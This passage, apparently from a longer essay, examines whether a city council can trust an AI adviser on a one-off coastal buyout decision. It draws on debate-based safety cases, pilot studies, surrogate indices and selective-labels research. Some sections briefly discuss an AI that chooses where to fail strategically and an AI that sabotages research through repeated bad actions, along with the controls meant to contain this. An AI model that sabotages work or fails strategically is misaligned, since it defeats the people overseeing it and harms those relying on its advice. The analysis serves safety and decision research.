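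An AI can have a very good average and still make disastrous decisions. Suppose the loss on each decision is between 0 and 1, and an AI's average loss over 10,000 decisions is 0.001, for a total of 10. The AI could have lost 0.001 every time, or failed completely on ten decisions and done perfectly on the other 9,990.

If those ten failures were random, the council would face a risk of only 1 in 1,000, which it might accept. But an AI is more likely to fail on cases unlike those it trained on, and the council's case is unusual. An AI might also choose where to fail. The UK's AI Security Institute notes in its alignment research agenda that standard learning theory treats failures as random, while the worst case for safety is an advanced model that controls them strategically.

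Pooling the decisions of many cities wouldn't help much either, because of the delay, k. If thirty cities ask the same model about buyouts, all thirty will have voted decades before anyone can retrain it on the first fifty-year result, so they could all make the same mistake.

### Debate-based arguments that need low stakes

Buhl and colleagues rely on the low-stakes assumption explicitly. They outline a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, for an AI that does research inside an AI company. It has four main claims:

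1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well.
2. An AI that plays well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the AI is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

They acknowledge that the last two claims fail when stakes are high. Retraining after a disaster comes too late, and a high-stakes setting by definition can't tolerate even a few errors.

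To see how much the fourth claim matters, suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions and gets one in a thousand wrong, independently. If sabotaging a project takes at least five bad actions, the AI will make enough of them in about 0.4% of runs. If it takes only one, the AI will make enough in about 63%. The safety case is designed to make sabotage require many bad actions by keeping the AI in an offline datacentre, resetting the datacentre between tasks and putting each finished research paper through several more debates. The council, by contrast, can't undo the demolition of 3,000 homes. The safety case also excludes questions that involve value judgements, and the council's question involves several.

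Other debate results are similarly limited because they guarantee only what an honest debater can achieve, and a trained AI may not always debate that well. Holland and colleagues note that debate-based safety cases need extra assumptions about training and deployment.

Buhl and colleagues suggest two ideas for high-stakes settings, though they are "far from confident" in them. One is to have the AI generate many possible actions and test them before taking any. The other is to search for situations in which the model would behave differently, so that developers can train on them. Buhl and colleagues don't consider the overall argument strong with current techniques, even for low stakes.

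### Turning one decision into several

The council can't ensure that the assumption is true, but it can risk less on its first step. Suppose that after all its checks, it is 60% confident that the advice to choose the buyout is right. Compared with building the wall, the buyout would gain the city $100 million if the advice is right and lose it $150 million if the advice is wrong. The expected gain from committing now, in millions of dollars, is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0, so the council has no reason to prefer either option.

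Now suppose the city can first run a pilot on two streets for an extra $5 million. If the advice is right, the pilot has a 70% chance of going well, and if the advice is wrong, a 30% chance. The council will continue after a good result and build the wall after a bad one.

- The advice is right and the pilot goes well: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- The advice is wrong and the pilot goes well: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

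A good result therefore raises the council's confidence to 0.42 / 0.54, or 78%. The plan is worth 0.42 × 100 − 0.12 × 150 − 5 = $19 million. The pilot is far from conclusive, but it lets the council avoid most of the bad buyouts.

A pilot is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If the council accepted the adviser's 80%, a bad result would lower its confidence to 63%, which is still above the 60% needed to break even. It would go ahead anyway, having wasted $5 million on the pilot. With these figures, the pilot is the best choice when the council's initial confidence is between about 43% and 74%.

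The pilot also has to test what the council doubts. If it had a 55% chance of going well when the advice was right and 45% when it was wrong, the plan would be worth only $1 million. A pilot that tests only whether the city can buy houses smoothly may be that weak, since the purchases could go well even if the wall was the better choice. The choice of streets matters too, because volunteers are likely to be those who most want to leave, and their experience may be a poor guide to everyone else's.

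People who study coastal retreat already recommend doing it in stages. Haasnoot, Lawrence and Magnan describe retreat as a sequence of actions over several decades, including land-use planning, compensation and finding new uses for the land. According to Eos' *A Road Map for Climate Retreat*, a community might begin by banning new building in risky areas, then move households as opportunities arise and stop new families from moving in. PreventionWeb quotes Lawrence's advice to start now and gain time with temporary protection while new development goes to less risky places.

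The council could follow this advice by banning new building in the district, repairing the existing flood barriers and offering to buy the lowest homes first. A later council could lift the building ban quite easily but couldn't bring back a demolished street, so the city should leave the steps it can't undo until it has learned what it can from the others. Early stages can also commit the city to later ones. Once half the residents have gone, the shops may close and the rest may have to leave, whether or not the buyout was a good idea.

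### Early signs of a late result

The pilot will produce results in two years, but the council wants to know the effects over fifty years. Online companies face a similar problem on a shorter timescale, since they test changes for days or weeks but care about the effects months later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most said effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

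In the exceptions, the early effect later reversed. Facebook removed some quality controls for a random group of users, who were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. People may put up with a worse service for a while before they give up on it. Similarly, residents could be pleased with new houses at first but miss their old neighbours later.

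In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) estimate a treatment's long-term effect from several early results. They have an experiment with only early results and a separate set of records with both early and final results. They use the records to work out how to predict the final result from the early ones. The treatment's effect on this prediction, called the surrogate index, is their estimate of its long-term effect.

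Suppose an experiment finds that smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. In older records, the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading. The estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6 percentage points.

The method needs three assumptions:

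- **Unconfoundedness:** after adjusting for known differences, the people who got the treatment are comparable with those who didn't. Random assignment ensures this.
- **Surrogacy:** the treatment affects the final result only through the early results.
- **Comparability:** the early results predict the final one in the same way in the experiment and in the older records.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in Riverside, California, which raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. An index based on the first six quarters, with records from three other places, gave an estimate of 6.1. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave 11.7, which was too high because the real effect faded. An index based on the first quarter alone gave 1.1, so the right waiting time was not obvious in advance.

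Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend, because nobody can test it without the long-term results. Athey and colleagues prove that if it fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data can't rule out any long-term effect. They suggest building a library of indices that have matched real long-term results in several studies. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a variant for cases where unrecorded factors distort the estimate.

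Sigerson and colleagues add that an index generally works only for the same kind of experiment. They also found that using the early version of the outcome is often hard to improve on, except in cases such as radical changes to a product. A buyout is a radical change, and few past buyouts are old enough to have fifty-year results. The council can treat the early signs as warnings, but it has no sound way to use them to forecast fifty years ahead.

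The city should choose its signs of success before the vote, because people who choose them afterwards can pick the flattering ones. Even then, staff may work towards the signs instead of the goal. One expert at the workshop described a company that knows users who are active after seven days tend to stay, so it sends everyone a notification every seven days. Similarly, the city's staff could raise the share of owners who accept an offer by overpaying them.

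### Results only for the option taken

Early signs still come only from the chosen option, which is the selective-labels problem again. The paper that named it, *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person.

D'Amour (2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*) encountered the problem while advising a company that made small loans. When an AI would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment records showed which of them was right. When the AI would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment record because the loan was never made. If this happens in 100 cases out of 1,000, the AI's number of bad loans is uncertain by up to 100. If there is only one decision to judge, it may be a case of this kind,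 with no record to check the AI against.

With many cases, an experiment can partly solve the problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, gave a judge in Wisconsin a computer-generated recommendation in a random half or so of bail hearings. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and the judge makes these decisions:

| | Released | Released and reoffended | Released and behaved |
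|---|---|---|---|
| Without advice | 700 | 100 | 600 |
| With advice | 650 | 80 | 570 |

The advice prevented 20 bad releases. Because the groups are random, they should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. The judge released 30 fewer of them in the group with advice, so 30 more must have had to pay bail needlessly. The advice therefore led to ten more mistakes overall, even though nobody knows the total number of needless bail decisions in either group. (This counts both kinds of mistake equally, which a court might not want to do.)

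In the real experiment, with 1,891 cases, the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions. The recommendations came from a simple scoring formula, so the result is weak evidence about current AI models. The design is more useful to the council than the result, because the council could give staff the AI's advice on a random half of several hundred smaller decisions, such as which damaged homes to repair while families wait to move. It can't randomize the choice between the wall and the buyout like this, because that is a single decision.

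### A record for people who aren't born yet

Someone may want to judge the council's decision in 2076, when most of the people who made it have gone. D'Amour points out that an AI's recommendation can be run again on an old case, because its inputs are usually known, while nobody can rerun a human decision. People also act on things they never write down, which biases later comparisons. The council can reduce both problems by completing a record before the vote. It should contain:

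- **The forecast**, with probabilities and dates, and whose costs it counts.
- **The reasons**, including the facts that would have changed the decision and any private doubts that influenced a vote.
- **The rejected option**, with its design, its expected cost and the adviser's forecast for it.
- **The adviser**, with the exact model version, instructions, documents and full answers. The developer may have withdrawn the model by 2076, so a link to it isn't enough.
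- **The signs of error**, with the level that would count as a warning and what the council would then do.

For the buyout, the last part might look like this:

| Sign | Forecast | Warning level | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who accept the first offer within two years | 70% | Below 50% | Pause the offers and reopen the wall plans |
| Average cost per home | $250,000 | Above $300,000 | Compare the total cost with the wall again |
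| Households that find a new home in the city | 80% | Below 60% | Build more homes before buying any more |

The $300,000 limit would bring the total to $900 million, about what the reference class of road projects predicted. Without a written limit, a council that had already spent $400 million could easily decide that $310,000 was close enough. New Zealand has national guidance on this kind of planning. *National guidance for adapting to coastal hazards and sea-level rise* (Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, 2018) discusses when and how to change course, because traditional fixed plans cope badly with a rising sea.

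Details of the rejected wall will help too. Engineers in 2076 won't have observed it, but they could estimate its cost from what similar towns paid for theirs, and use the harbour gauge to estimate how it would have performed. One such comparison would provide little evidence of the adviser's reliability. Records from thirty cities, kept in the same format, could provide the reference class that this council didn't have.

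### When waiting costs too much

The sea keeps rising while a pilot project runs. Haasnoot et al. (2019) found in *Generic adaptation pathways for coastal archetypes* that there are fewer ways to adapt as the sea rises, and that coasts need to start adapting earlier than planners expected. They look for short-term decisions that keep options open at little cost, which doing nothing may not do.

Before counting the cost of delay, the pilot was worth $19 million more than voting today. If two more years without protection add a 10% chance of a flood that does $120 million of damage, the delay costs $12 million on average and the pilot is still worthwhile. If the chance is 20%, the delay costs $24 million and the council should decide now. But if a $3 million temporary barrier halved the damage, the delay would cost $15 million in total at that 20% chance, and the pilot would be ahead by $4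 million.

Sometimes a council cannot take a smaller step first. Suppose a storm destroys half the district, and the national government offers to pay for either option if the council chooses within a month. The council must compare its confidence that a buyout is right with the break-even level, which is the loss if wrong divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. With a loss of $150 million and a gain of $100 million, that is 150/250, or 60%. If a mistaken buyout would cost $400 million instead, the council would need to be 80% confident.

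The choice of what to count can matter more than the council's confidence in the adviser. If the council counts the $150 million that households might lose without compensation, the buyout would lose $50 million even if the adviser was right about the city's costs. No level of confidence in the adviser would then justify the buyout on these figures.

The best argument for following the advice is that the alternative also relies on someone's untested judgement. If the adviser has predicted the effects of other cities' decisions more accurately than the staff have, the staff's discomfort isn't a good reason to overrule it. This argument is weaker if the staff have found a specific error in the adviser's reasoning, or if the adviser's record comes only from questions about tides.

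The best argument for refusing the buyout is that it would be harder to correct if it proved mistaken. The city could still buy the homes after building a wall, but it couldn't restore the neighbourhood after demolishing them. This is a good reason to choose the wall when the council's confidence is close to the break-even level. The advantage shrinks if people feel safe behind the wall and build another thousand homes there, so a council that refuses the buyout for this reason should also ban new building in the district.
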